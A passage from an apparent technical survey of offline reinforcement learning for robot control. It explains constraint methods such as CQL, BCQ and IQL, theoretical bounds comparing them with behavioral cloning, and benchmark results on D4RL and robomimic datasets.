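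In the plug example, the penalty at first pushes the twist's value down and the tilt's value up equally hard. The squared error keeps the tilt's value near 0.50, because recordings of tilts supply a target. No recording supplies a target for the twist, so its value keeps falling. Once it is well below 0.50, the target for the hasty approach returns to 0.45 and the arm chooses the careful approach.

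Kumar and colleagues also analysed a version in which the average Q-value of the current policy's actions replaces the logarithm. With unlimited data, each update then gives

Q(s, a) = target − c × (π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1)

If the policy always takes an action that makes up 10% of the data, the action's estimated value falls by 9c. The estimate rises a little for an action that the policy takes less often than the behaviour policy does, so individual estimates can still be too high. But the correction never raises the average estimate over the policy's own actions, and the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. With limited data, this bound holds only if c is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues compared estimates with actual returns on three tasks, and found that CQL's estimates were too low, while those of the other methods tended to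 be too high.

They proved that this version is equivalent to maximising the return in the recorded data minus a penalty on the distance from the behaviour policy, which is why Mao and colleagues count CQL as a density constraint. In the example with one good move in ten, the resulting policy chooses the good move with probability 0.1 + 0.045/c, capped at 1. The probability is 0.145 for c = 1, 0.55 for c = 0.1 and 1 for c = 0.05.

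CQL's results depend on the average quality of the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes tests on two simulated walking tasks, using datasets that mixed expert and random behaviour. Performance fell as the random share grew, even though expert behaviour was still present.

### A support constraint: BCQ

A support constraint replaces the maximum over all actions with

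max Q(s′, a′), taken over actions with π_b(a′ | s′) > ε

An action's frequency doesn't matter once it is above the threshold ε. The policy in the earlier example can choose the good move every time and earn 1, whereas a density constraint with a total variation of 0.05 would limit it to 0.15.

In a task with few states and actions, the program can look up which actions the dataset contains. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, the values are then exact for any policy that stays within the recorded transitions. One record of each transition is enough. In a random environment, exact values may require unlimited data, because the true probabilities of the outcomes can't be determined from a few records.

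With camera images or continuous forces, the same state rarely occurs twice, so a look-up table is no help. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm for such tasks, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), uses a model of the data to propose actions:

1. Train a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into actions resembling those recorded in similar states.
2. For the next state in each recorded transition, draw n candidate actions from this model.
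3. Let a second network shift each candidate by at most Φ towards a higher estimated value.
4. Score each candidate with two Q-networks, giving more weight to the lower score.
5. Train both Q-networks towards the reward plus γ times the best candidate's score.
6. When the arm acts, draw and shift n candidates for the current state in the same way, and take the one with the highest Q-value.

The weighting in step 4 discourages actions whose values are uncertain. If the two scores are 0.5 and 0.9 and the lower one has a weight of 0.75, the result is 0.6. The two networks' scores are more likely to differ where there is little relevant data, so the weighting steers the policy towards states that the data cover well.

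The settings n and Φ determine how closely BCQ imitates the data. It is equivalent to behavioral cloning with one candidate and no shift, and becomes ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the allowed shift grow without limit. If the generative model is accurate and Φ is zero, a good move that makes up 10% of the data appears among the n candidates with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.10 for one candidate, 0.65 for ten and 0.96 for thirty. A move that makes up 0.1% of the data appears among ten candidates only 1% of the time, so BCQ still usually misses very rare actions.

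On the three Hopper datasets, BCQ's value estimates stayed stable, while DDPG's did not. This suggests that restricting the candidates fixed the intended problem. But BCQ's performance is limited by its generative model. If the model proposes a movement halfway between left and right, the Q-network has to extrapolate its value, and the original problem returns. If the model never proposes a rare but good action, the policy cannot choose it. Mao and colleagues cite two later, simpler versions of BCQ that left out the shifts in step 3 without losing performance.

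### A sample constraint: IQL

A sample constraint takes the maximum over recorded actions only:

max Q(s′, a′), taken over actions for which (s′, a′) is in the dataset

If each state occurs only once, this maximum has a single candidate and improves nothing. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids this by training a network, V(s), that pools the recorded actions of similar states. V(s) estimates an upper *expectile* of their Q-values, which is an average that gives more weight to high values. The loss is

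weight × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where the weight is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. (This τ is not the temperature of the earlier sections.) At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. If a tenth of the recorded moves are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, V(s) is 0.10 at τ = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7, 0.50 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99.

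IQL has four steps:

1. Train V(s) on the recorded states and actions with the loss above.
2. Train Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ × V(s′), using the ordinary squared error.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the values settle.
4. Train the policy by cloning the recorded actions, with each one weighted by exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

The program never looks up the value of an unrecorded action. Steps 1 and 2 use separate networks so that lucky outcomes don't inflate an action's value. Suppose pushing the plug succeeds 30% of the time. With a single network and τ = 0.9, the emphasis on high values would also apply to the random outcomes, and pushing would be valued at 0.79. In IQL, the average in step 2 gives the correct 0.30, and the emphasis in step 1 applies only to the choice between actions.

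Repeating the two steps allows stitching, because V carries high values back through several states. Suppose a robot arm is five decisions from success, and in each state one recorded action in ten leads onwards and the rest end the attempt. Ignoring the discount, the starting state's value is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, under the behaviour policy and 1 under a policy that always chooses correctly. IQL estimates it as 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, with τ = 0.9, and as about 0.65 with τ = 0.99.

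Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze, using a dataset of one successful path and 99 random ones. A method that evaluated the behaviour policy and improved on it only once produced values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the correct values. They also found that a large τ was essential in bigger mazes that required stitching. But a τ close to 1 makes training harder, since V then depends on a few high values. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

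The weighted cloning in step 4 adds a density constraint. V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so with enough data and a flexible policy, the result is

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

This is the earlier KL optimum with λ = 1/β. Kostrikov and colleagues set β to 10 for the mazes, 3 for walking tasks, and 0.5 for kitchen and robot-hand tasks. If the Q-values were 1 and 0, as in the example with one good move in ten, the policy would choose the good move with probability over 0.99 at β = 10, 0.69 at β = 3, and 0.15 at β = 0.5, which is close to plain cloning. Actual Q-values have other scales, so these probabilities only illustrate how much β matters.

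For a pricing problem, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) replaces the weighted cloning with choosing whichever of ten prices has the highest Q-value. This works if the data include every price in comparable situations. Otherwise, the method may choose a price whose value the network estimated without supporting data, which reintroduces extrapolation error at the last step.

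Of the three kinds of constraint, a sample constraint protects best against extrapolation error, but it can also be the most limiting. If every operator pushed with either 8 or 12 newtons and the ideal force is 10, IQL never estimates the value of pushing with 10. Its policy network might still produce that force by averaging, but nothing in the training would show that it is better.

### Searching near the recorded actions

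Mao and colleagues proposed a *neighbourhood constraint* as a compromise. It allows any action within a distance ε of a recorded one:

max Q(s′, a′), taken over actions with ‖a′ − a‖ ≤ ε for some recorded pair (s′, a)

With a radius of 2 newtons, the search in the last example would include 10 newtons. The search needs no generative model, and it would not reach the midpoint between two widely separated actions, whereas TD3+BC might.

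The radius also varies with the quality of the recorded action. Mao and colleagues set it to

ε × exp(−k × A(s, a))

where the *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s) and k controls how strongly the radius responds. With ε = 0.1 and k = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of 0.037, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.27. The program searches widely around poor actions, where there is more to gain, and stays close to good ones. The advantage is fairly reliable for this purpose because it concerns recorded actions only.

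Mao and colleagues' algorithm, ANQ, extends IQL with an additional network. This network takes a recorded state and action and proposes a small change to the action that raises its Q-value, with a penalty for large changes. V(s) and the policy learn from the improved actions instead of the recorded ones, but the rest is like IQL. ANQ is roughly a sample-constrained method like IQL when the penalty is extremely large, and roughly unconstrained Q-learning when there is no penalty. As Mao and colleagues reduced the penalty, the estimated values rose and sometimes diverged, while performance first improved and then declined.

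In tests on mixtures of random and expert data, ANQ generally outperformed CQL, IQL and SPOT, a newer support-constrained method, and its lead grew as the share of expert data shrank. Its lead over IQL and SPOT also grew as the researchers deleted more data from a set of maze tasks. These results support the claim that density constraints do worse when the data is poor on average, and that sample constraints do worse when it is sparse.

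The theory behind ANQ is less practical. Mao and colleagues proved that the neighbourhoods approximate the full range of the behaviour policy's actions if a state has enough recorded actions. The number required grows roughly as (2/ε)ᵈ, where ε is the neighbourhood radius and d is the number of components in an action. For the connector arm's six-number actions, halving the radius requires at least 64 times as many recorded actions in the same state.

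### Learning the strength of the constraint

Each of these methods has at least one setting that controls how closely it follows the data, and the best setting depends on the dataset. Noisy recordings need a looser constraint than expert recordings. The usual way to choose a setting is to try several and compare the resulting policies in the environment, but offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that two strong methods score much lower when they have to use one setting for all datasets.

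Their method, ASPC, adjusts the α of TD3+BC during training. The program first updates the policy with the current α. It then calculates how a slightly different α would have changed the updated policy, and shifts α to reduce the sum of three terms:

- the TD3+BC loss of the updated policy;
- the squared change in the average Q-value that the update caused;
- the largest change in the cloning error, which counts for more if the Q-values changed a lot or the policy is already far from the data.

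The last two terms keep α from changing so quickly that either the reward or the imitation dominates. Because the extra calculation requires a lot of computing power, the program updates α much less often than the policy.

Tan and colleagues used one configuration for 39 datasets and report an average improvement of 35% over their baseline. They also gave the Q-network an extra layer and a normalisation step that makes training more stable. In the comparison with TD3+BC, both methods used this improved Q-network, so the difference in their results comes from the adaptive α. Tan and colleagues proved that performance never declines if each update raises the Q-values enough to outweigh the risk of departing from the data. The proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm, because the actual one only encourages updates to meet this condition.

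### Unfamiliar states

These constraints all restrict actions, but a policy can also fail because it reaches states missing from the data. Kumar and colleagues point out that these states do not affect the training of the Q-values, which uses only recorded states. The problem appears when the policy starts to act, as it does with a cloned policy.

Staying close to recorded actions limits this shift only partly. Mao and colleagues compared a policy that stays within ε of recorded actions with one that takes only recorded actions. If a change of one unit in the action changes the distribution of next states by at most K, the total variation between the states that the two policies visit is at most

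γ × K × ε / (2 × (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.5. In the worst case, therefore, even very small deviations could make the policy spend about half its time in different states.

Fujimoto and Gu found signs of the problem when they ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. The difference was usually small for policies trained online with TD3, but large for all the offline methods they tested. These included TD3+BC, whose policy always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy cannot explain the variation. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states missing from the training data. The results also varied considerably depending on exactly when training stopped, and an offline learner cannot test several versions to find the best one.

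## Proofs comparing offline reinforcement learning with cloning

Whether offline reinforcement learning does better than cloning depends on the recordings. Several theorems describe this dependence for tasks with a finite number of states.

### Pessimism

The theorems analyse an algorithm that keeps a table with one value for each state and action. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities from the records and repeats the update

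Q(s, a) ← average recorded reward − b(s, a) + γ × (estimated average of max Q(s′, a′))

The penalty b(s, a) shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state-action pair (s, a) appears in the data. The final policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Researchers call this approach *pessimism*. CQL also lowers Q-values, but without counting how often each pair appears.

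Suppose that with the plug at the rim of the socket, operators tilted it 100 times and succeeded 50 times, and one operator twisted it once and succeeded by luck. With a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action was tried, tilting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and twisting is worth 1 − 1 = 0. Without the penalty, the arm would always twist, because twisting would be worth 1 and tilting only 0.5.

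Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, chose a penalty large enough that, with high probability, the learned policy earns at least its estimated value. That estimate is at least as high as the optimal policy's, because the algorithm picks the highest values. The optimal policy's estimate is too low by at most twice its penalties, once for the deduction and once for sampling error. After enough updates, therefore,

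J(optimal) − J(learned) ≤ 2 × (total penalty along the optimal policy's route)

The guarantee depends only on the records along that route. Other actions can be rare in the data without weakening it, because the penalty stops the learner from choosing them on little evidence.

### How well the data cover the best policy

The *coverage coefficient* C\* measures how thin the records are along the optimal policy's route:

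C\* = max d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a), taken over all state-action pairs

Here d\*(s, a) is the pair's share of the optimal policy's discounted occupancy, and μ(s, a) is its share of the records. C\* is the largest ratio d\*(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. For example, if tilting at the rim makes up 2% of the optimal policy's decisions and 0.5% of the records, its ratio is 4.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that C\* is never below 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1. It equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy, and it is infinite if the data lack even one state-action pair that this policy uses. If a tenth of the records come from the optimal policy, C\* is at most 10, whatever the rest contain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that offline learning can succeed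 with enough data if C\* is finite. If C\* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy.

C\* can make a dataset look worse than it is. Suppose the optimal policy spends half its time in one state, and the data are spread evenly over 100 states with four actions each. C\* is then 0.5/0.0025 = 200. Chen and colleagues describe a refined version that caps the optimal policy's share of any state-action pair at 1/S, where S is the number of states. This version is 0.01/0.0025 = 4 in the example, and many of the same bounds hold with it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement, which averages over the environment models that are plausible given the data instead of considering the worst one.

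### Three bounds and a worked example

Kumar and colleagues assume that the total discounted reward of an episode is at most 1, as in a task that the learner either completes or fails. H is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), and N is the number of recorded decisions. The gap is now measured from the optimal policy, not from the teacher. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorems give:

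- **Theorem 4.1, cloning:** gap ≤ (C\* − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- **Theorem 4.2, pessimistic offline reinforcement learning:** gap ≤ √(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N
- **Theorem 4.3, any offline method when C\* = 1:** gap ≥ SH/N in at least one task

In Theorem 4.1, the first term is the cost of copying imperfect behaviour, which more data cannot remove. The second is the cost of states missing from the data. Both terms in Theorem 4.2 shrink as the data grow. With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded decisions, the upper bounds are:

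| C\* | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Above 1, so no guarantee | 0.42 |

With 100 million records and C\* = 1.01, the bound for cloning would still be 0.50, while the one for offline reinforcement learning would fall to 0.01.

These guarantees cover the worst case and don't predict actual scores. How close cloning comes to its bound depends on how people collected the data. Suppose each correct decision earns 0.01, any mistake ends the attempt, and the teacher makes a mistake in 1% of decisions. During recording, an assistant puts the robot back on its route after each mistake and the recording continues, so C\* is about 1.01. The clone makes mistakes at the same rate, but nobody puts it back. With γ = 0.99, it earns about 0.50 where a perfect policy earns 1, which is almost exactly the loss that the bound allows.

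The loss is much smaller if the recordings are complete, uninterrupted episodes from the usual starting positions. With C\* = 1.01, each state-action pair that the optimal policy uses has at least 1/1.01 of its occupancy under that policy. Return is linear in occupancy, so the recorded behaviour earns at least 99% of the optimal return if no reward is negative. A clone trained on enough of these recordings loses only about 0.01. For such data, 1 − 1/C\* can replace (C\* − 1)H/2, and cloning has the better guarantee until C\* reaches about 1.12. At C\* = 2, the bounds on loss are 0.51 for cloning and 0.16 for offline reinforcement learning.

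### Why no method wins on perfect demonstrations

When all the data come from a deterministic optimal policy, each recorded state is paired with a single, optimal action, so reward information can't lead to a better choice there. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, where every method has to guess.

A state that makes up a share p of the teacher's decisions is missing from N records with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that a new decision falls in that state and the state is missing from the records is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most about 0.37/N. Summed over all S states, this is at most 0.37 × S/N per decision, or 0.37 × SH/N over a horizon of H decisions. A million decisions make up n = 10,000 episodes of H = 100 decisions, so N = nH and SH/N equals S/n. The horizon cancels, as it did in the bound that Foster and colleagues proved for deterministic teachers.

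In the table's first row, the bound of 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning includes uncertainty about values, which is harmless when there is only one recorded action to choose. The row therefore doesn't show that offline reinforcement learning does worse than cloning on perfect data. A learner that generalises sensibly to new states can also do better than either bound, since both assume that the learner guesses in those states.

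### Conditions that favour rewards

Rewards are more useful when the task has few *critical states*, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing a wide room can head in many directions and still reach the door, but at a narrow doorway it has to go straight ahead. Kumar and colleagues define a non-critical state as one with a large set of actions whose Q-values are within ε/H of the best, while all other actions are clearly worse. Rewards help the learner find this set, whereas a clone also copies the teacher's occasional bad actions. They proved that a form of offline reinforcement learning has at least as good a guarantee as cloning if every policy meets about one critical state per episode on average. The proof doesn't apply to a cliff path, where every state is critical.

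The assumptions behind this proof are hard to satisfy together. The proof requires near-perfect data, with C\* at most 1 + 1/N, and several records of every action in every state. But with such a small C\*, the dataset contains on average no more than one record of an action the optimal policy never takes. Both conditions can therefore hold only if the optimal policy uses nearly every action. The proof illustrates how rewards can help, but it applies to few real datasets.

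Changed starting positions also raise C\*. If the plug starts to the right of the socket in 10% of the recordings but in half of later attempts, the ratio for decisions on that side is 5, even with a perfect teacher. Kumar and colleagues count this as a case for offline reinforcement learning. The theorem supports that view only weakly, because a clone of a perfect teacher still acts correctly wherever it has recordings. Their experiments in small grid worlds are more direct evidence.

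Noisy recordings can help because they include states just off the best route, and their rewards show which actions led back to it and which led to failure. To collect such recordings, Kumar and colleagues suggest running a cloned policy and adding its attempts, including the failures, to the demonstrations.

For their theorem on noisy data, every pair that makes up at least b/H of the optimal policy's decisions must make up at least b of the records. The bound for offline reinforcement learning is then

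gap ≤ √(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C\*S/N

With b = √H/N, this bound grows as √H, while the bound for cloning perfect demonstrations grows as H. Kumar and colleagues conclude that noisy data can be better than an equal amount of expert data in long tasks. But at a horizon of 100, this choice of b gives a bound of more than 10, even though no policy can lose more than 1. The best choice of b in the running example lowers the bound to about 0.21, still well above the 0.01 for cloning. The evidence in favor of noisy data therefore comes mainly from simulator experiments.

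### Stitching two failures into a success

Suppose a robot has to collect two coins in a maze, each worth 0.5. From the start, it takes an upper or a lower passage to a hall, and from there a left or a right passage to the end. One coin is in the upper passage and the other is in the right one. The data contain two failed episodes:

1. Upper passage, hall, left passage: return 0.5.
2. Lower passage, hall, right passage: return 0.5.

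Ignoring penalties and the discount, Q-learning works backwards and assigns 0.5 to the right passage and 0 to the left, so the hall is worth 0.5. The upper passage is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the lower one 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The learned policy goes up and then right and collects both coins, which neither recorded episode did.

A clone that sees only its current position chooses each passage half the time. It collects both coins in a quarter of attempts and earns 0.5 on average, as the linearity argument predicts. A clone that remembers its path can reproduce the two episodes exactly, in which case it never succeeds. Keeping only the best episodes doesn't help, because the two are tied. Keeping both changes nothing, and keeping one makes the clone repeat that failure. Discarding episodes also has a drawback in larger datasets, since keeping a tenth of the data multiplies cloning's SH/N term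 by ten.

Improving the behaviour policy only once would solve the coin maze, but it worked poorly in the U-shaped maze described earlier. It fails when a good route begins with a choice that usually turned out badly. Suppose one door leads to a certain reward of 0.3, and another leads to a room where one recorded action in ten earns 1 and the rest earn nothing. The second door is worth only 0.1 under the behaviour policy, so a policy improved only once chooses the first door. Full Q-learning values the second door at 1. Kumar and colleagues proved that repeated improvement can gain more than a single improvement when each further improvement still finds much better actions, which is most likely when the behaviour policy is poor.

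Stitching matters more in long tasks, because complete successes become rare much faster than their parts. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes this argument for scheduling problems with randomly generated solutions. If a route takes ten decisions with four options each, about one random episode in a million follows it. But if the data include 30 random choices at each position on the route, the chance that at least one of the ten needed moves is missing is below 0.2%.

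The parts can also come from successes. *Digi-Q* (2025), which trains programs to operate devices, gives an example where the learner completed a task efficiently by combining parts of a long, roundabout success and a short failure. However, the recorded episodes have to share a state, or at least pass through ones that the learner treats as equivalent. If the right passage had a locked door and the state did not include whether the robot held the key, the stitched route could fail.

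### Demonstrations can reduce trial and error

Demonstrations can also reduce the practice an online learner needs. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) analyses a method that first clones the demonstrator and then runs online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for diverging from the cloned policy. The cloning step adds one imaginary record of every action in every state to the data, so that no action has a probability of zero.

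The clone is the reference policy here, and the KL term is a sum over the episode. The best penalised score is at least as high as the teacher's. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best score, then

J(learned) ≥ J(teacher) − ε − λ × KL(teacher‖clone)

because removing the penalty can only raise the learned policy's score. With n demonstrations and A actions, the KL term is of order SAH/n. More demonstrations therefore allow a larger λ, up to about nε/(SAH), for the same final loss.

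A larger λ saves practice because it makes the penalised score curve more sharply around its maximum. Once the errors in the Q-values are small compared with λ, the loss they cause is proportional to their square divided by λ. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that H⁵S²A/(λε) practice episodes are enough, apart from constants and logarithms. Inserting the largest allowed λ gives

practice episodes ≈ H⁶S³A² / (nε²)

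Doubling the demonstrations halves this number. The formula isn't a useful forecast for a real task, because its numerator is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ with 100 states, four actions and a horizon of 100. The theorem also assumes a nearly optimal teacher and doesn't guarantee that the learner will outperform the teacher. If the teacher is deterministic, a clone trained on enough demonstrations is nearly as good as the teacher before any practice, so practice adds little. The same rate holds if people compare pairs of the clone's attempts instead of supplying rewards, provided there are enough comparisons and demonstrations.

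Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, settled how much data the penalised problem needs, up to logarithms, when the learner can try any action in any state of a simulator. For K state-action pairs and a wide range of target gaps ε, the number of simulated decisions is of order

KH³ / (ε × max(ε, λ))

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Earlier guarantees that fell as 1/ε grew with H⁵. With 400 pairs, a horizon of 100, ε = 1 and λ = 10, the formula gives 40 million decisions, compared with 400 million without a penalty. But this gap is in the penalised score. If λ is small enough for the penalised optimum to be nearly optimal whatever the reference policy, the saving disappears. The penalty therefore saves data only if the reference policy is already close to a good one, which is what demonstrations can provide. For learners that can't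 choose which state to sample, the known bounds still grow faster with the horizon.

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, limit practice differently. Their program considers only policies whose behaviour lies within a certain distance of the clone's, and this distance shrinks as 1/√n. In each of T rounds, it tries two of these policies and a person says which attempt was better. The total shortfall over all rounds is at most of order

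√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √(T/(np))

where p is the smallest nonzero probability with which the teacher visits any state-action pair. For 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, this is about 93 with 10,000 demonstrations and 11 with a million. The demonstrations have to come from an optimal teacher. Macuglia and colleagues cite an earlier result by Xie and colleagues in which recordings from non-experts gave no such statistical advantage to a learner that could practise with rewards.

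## Simulator experiments that train different methods on the same data

The bounds in the previous section describe worst cases, so researchers need experiments to measure the typical difference between cloning and offline reinforcement learning. They train several methods on the same recordings and run the resulting policies in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning has done well when the recordings came from programs of mixed quality. Results on human demonstrations conflict, partly because of how researchers tuned each method.

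### D4RL

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides simulated tasks with fixed datasets, because earlier tests had relied on recordings of partly trained reinforcement learning agents. It keeps such recordings for three walking and running tasks and adds other kinds of data. In the maze tasks, the data show a route planner steering a ball or a four-legged robot, mostly towards goals other than the one in the test, so the learner has to combine parts of different routes. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball, and the human dataset has only 25 demonstrations of each. A typical D4RL dataset contains about a million decisions.

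To make tasks comparable, Fu and colleagues rescaled the returns:

score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

The expert in the Adroit tasks is a policy cloned from human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning, so a score of 100 on these tasks does not correspond to human performance.

Fu and colleagues tested cloning and a range of offline methods. The offline methods matched an expert agent when trained on its recordings, and did better than a mediocre agent when trained on that agent's recordings. When half the data came from an expert and half from a mediocre agent, scores on two of the three walking and running tasks were about the same as with the mediocre data alone. The larger mazes and the small human datasets were also hard for these methods. But in the Adroit and four-legged maze tasks, where trial and error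 rarely finds the reward, many offline methods beat an agent that practised online.

D4RL uses simulators because researchers would otherwise have to run each new policy in the real world or estimate its return from logged data, and such estimates are unreliable. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 advertising contest where, despite a huge dataset, the estimates were too noisy to separate the top entries from the baseline. However, D4RL's simulated tasks leave out much of the randomness found in medicine or financial markets.

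Programs still generate most public datasets of this kind. *Minari* (2026) describes a library of 338 datasets that now includes D4RL. Trained agents, bots or scripts generated 303 of them.

### Human demonstrations in robomimic

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports the main test on human data. For its benchmark, robomimic, six people steered simulated robot arms with smartphones. The tasks were to lift a cube, move a can into a bin, put a square nut on a rod, pass a hammer between two arms, and assemble a frame and hang a tool on it.

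The "skilled" datasets in the table below contain 200 demonstrations, usually from one experienced operator. The "mixed" datasets contain 300 demonstrations from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. For the two easiest tasks, the researchers also recorded episodes from a reinforcement learning agent at several stages of its training, 1,500 for the cube task and 3,900 for the can task. At most stages the agent never succeeded, and at the last few it succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The harder tasks have no machine recordings because the agent could not learn them.

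The offline methods received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The researchers tuned each method separately for machine, skilled and mixed data, though they tuned CQL mainly on the machine recordings of the cube task. The success rates, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

| Task | Data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
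| Can | Machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can | Skilled | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can | Mixed | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Nut | Skilled | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Nut | Mixed | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Hammer | Skilled | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Hammer | Mixed | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Frame and tool | Skilled | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BCQ was the best of these four methods on both machine datasets but did worse than plain cloning on every human dataset in the table. Memory helped in every row but the last. It also helped on that row's dataset when the input was camera images, raising success from 20.0% to 67.3%.

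### Why memory helped

The clone with memory uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one decision to the next. It trains on sequences of ten decisions, or half a second of movement. Memory raised success by only about five points on the machine data, because the agent that produced the data chose its actions from the current state alone. People's actions also depend on what they have just done and what they plan to do next. When someone pauses, for example, the scene looks the same at the start of the pause as at the end, so a clone without memory has no information about when to move again. The connector robot without history may have frozen for the same reason.

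People also solve a task in several ways. The clones in robomimic could represent this because they output a mixture of five bell curves instead of a single action. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, the success rate of the clone with memory fell from 65.3% to 27.3% on the mixed hammer data and from 78.0% to 58.0% on the mixed nut data. On the skilled data for the same two tasks, the change lowered the success rate by only two points.

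Finally, demonstrators differ in skill. The experienced operators took an average of 185 decisions to place the nut, and the inexperienced ones took 357. A clone with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time after training on 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair, and 39.3% after training on 100 from the inexperienced pair. Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's raised its success to 73.3%, but lowered plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% and BCQ from 32.0% to 15.3%.

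### Why the offline methods failed on human data

Mandlekar and colleagues tested whether BCQ's action model or its Q-values caused its poor results by giving it the same kind of action model as the plain clone, with the same settings. At run time, the two differed only in how they picked an action. On the skilled can data, the clone sampled an action from its model and succeeded 95.3% of the time. BCQ picked the action with the highest Q-value and succeeded 32.0% of the time, so using the learned Q-values made performance worse.

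One possible reason is that when every recorded episode ends in success, the Q-values can separate good actions from bad ones only by how soon success follows. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BCQ and CQL also did worse than cloning on a dataset that included failures. For that dataset, an operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once putting the can in the bin and once throwing it out of reach. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning and 70.0% for cloning with memory. The best result, 75.3%, came from IRIS, a hybrid that uses learned values to choose the next subgoal and a clone with memory to reach it. Yet the rewards in this dataset were enough to solve the task, because using them to discard the failures would leave 100 good demonstrations, and in a separate test that many were enough to train a nearly perfect clone.

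The cloned policies appear to have outperformed the demonstrator here, since only half the demonstrations succeeded. However, Mandlekar and colleagues saved 40 versions of each policy during training, ran each one for 50 attempts and reported the best result. If every version had a true success rate of 50%, the best of the 40 would still score about 65% by chance.

They also trained the clone with memory on 200 demonstrations per task from a real arm. In 30 attempts at each task, it lifted the cube 96.7% of the time, moved the can 73.3% and hung the tool 3.3%. In simulation, using camera images, its success rates were 100%, 98.0% and 67.3%. They did not tune the real-arm policies or choose among saved versions, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of real physics. They did not run BCQ or CQL on the real arm, so the ranking of the methods comes only from simulation.

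### CQL before and after tuning

Kumar and colleagues, whose theorems the previous section described, reached a more favourable verdict on offline reinforcement learning. They trained clones and CQL on the same expert data from three sources:

- **Human:** demonstrations of the Adroit hand tasks.
- **Scripted arm:** 5,000 successful episodes for each of three tasks in which a robot arm opens a drawer and grasps the object inside, sometimes after clearing an obstruction.
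- **Scripted maze runner:** 500,000 decisions by the four-legged robot.

The success rates, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

| Task | Data | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | Human | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Open a door | Human | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Twirl a pen | Human | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| Move a ball | Human | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Open drawer and grasp | Scripted | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
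| Close another drawer first | Scripted | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Remove an object first | Scripted | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Medium maze | Scripted | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Medium maze, varied starts | Scripted | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |

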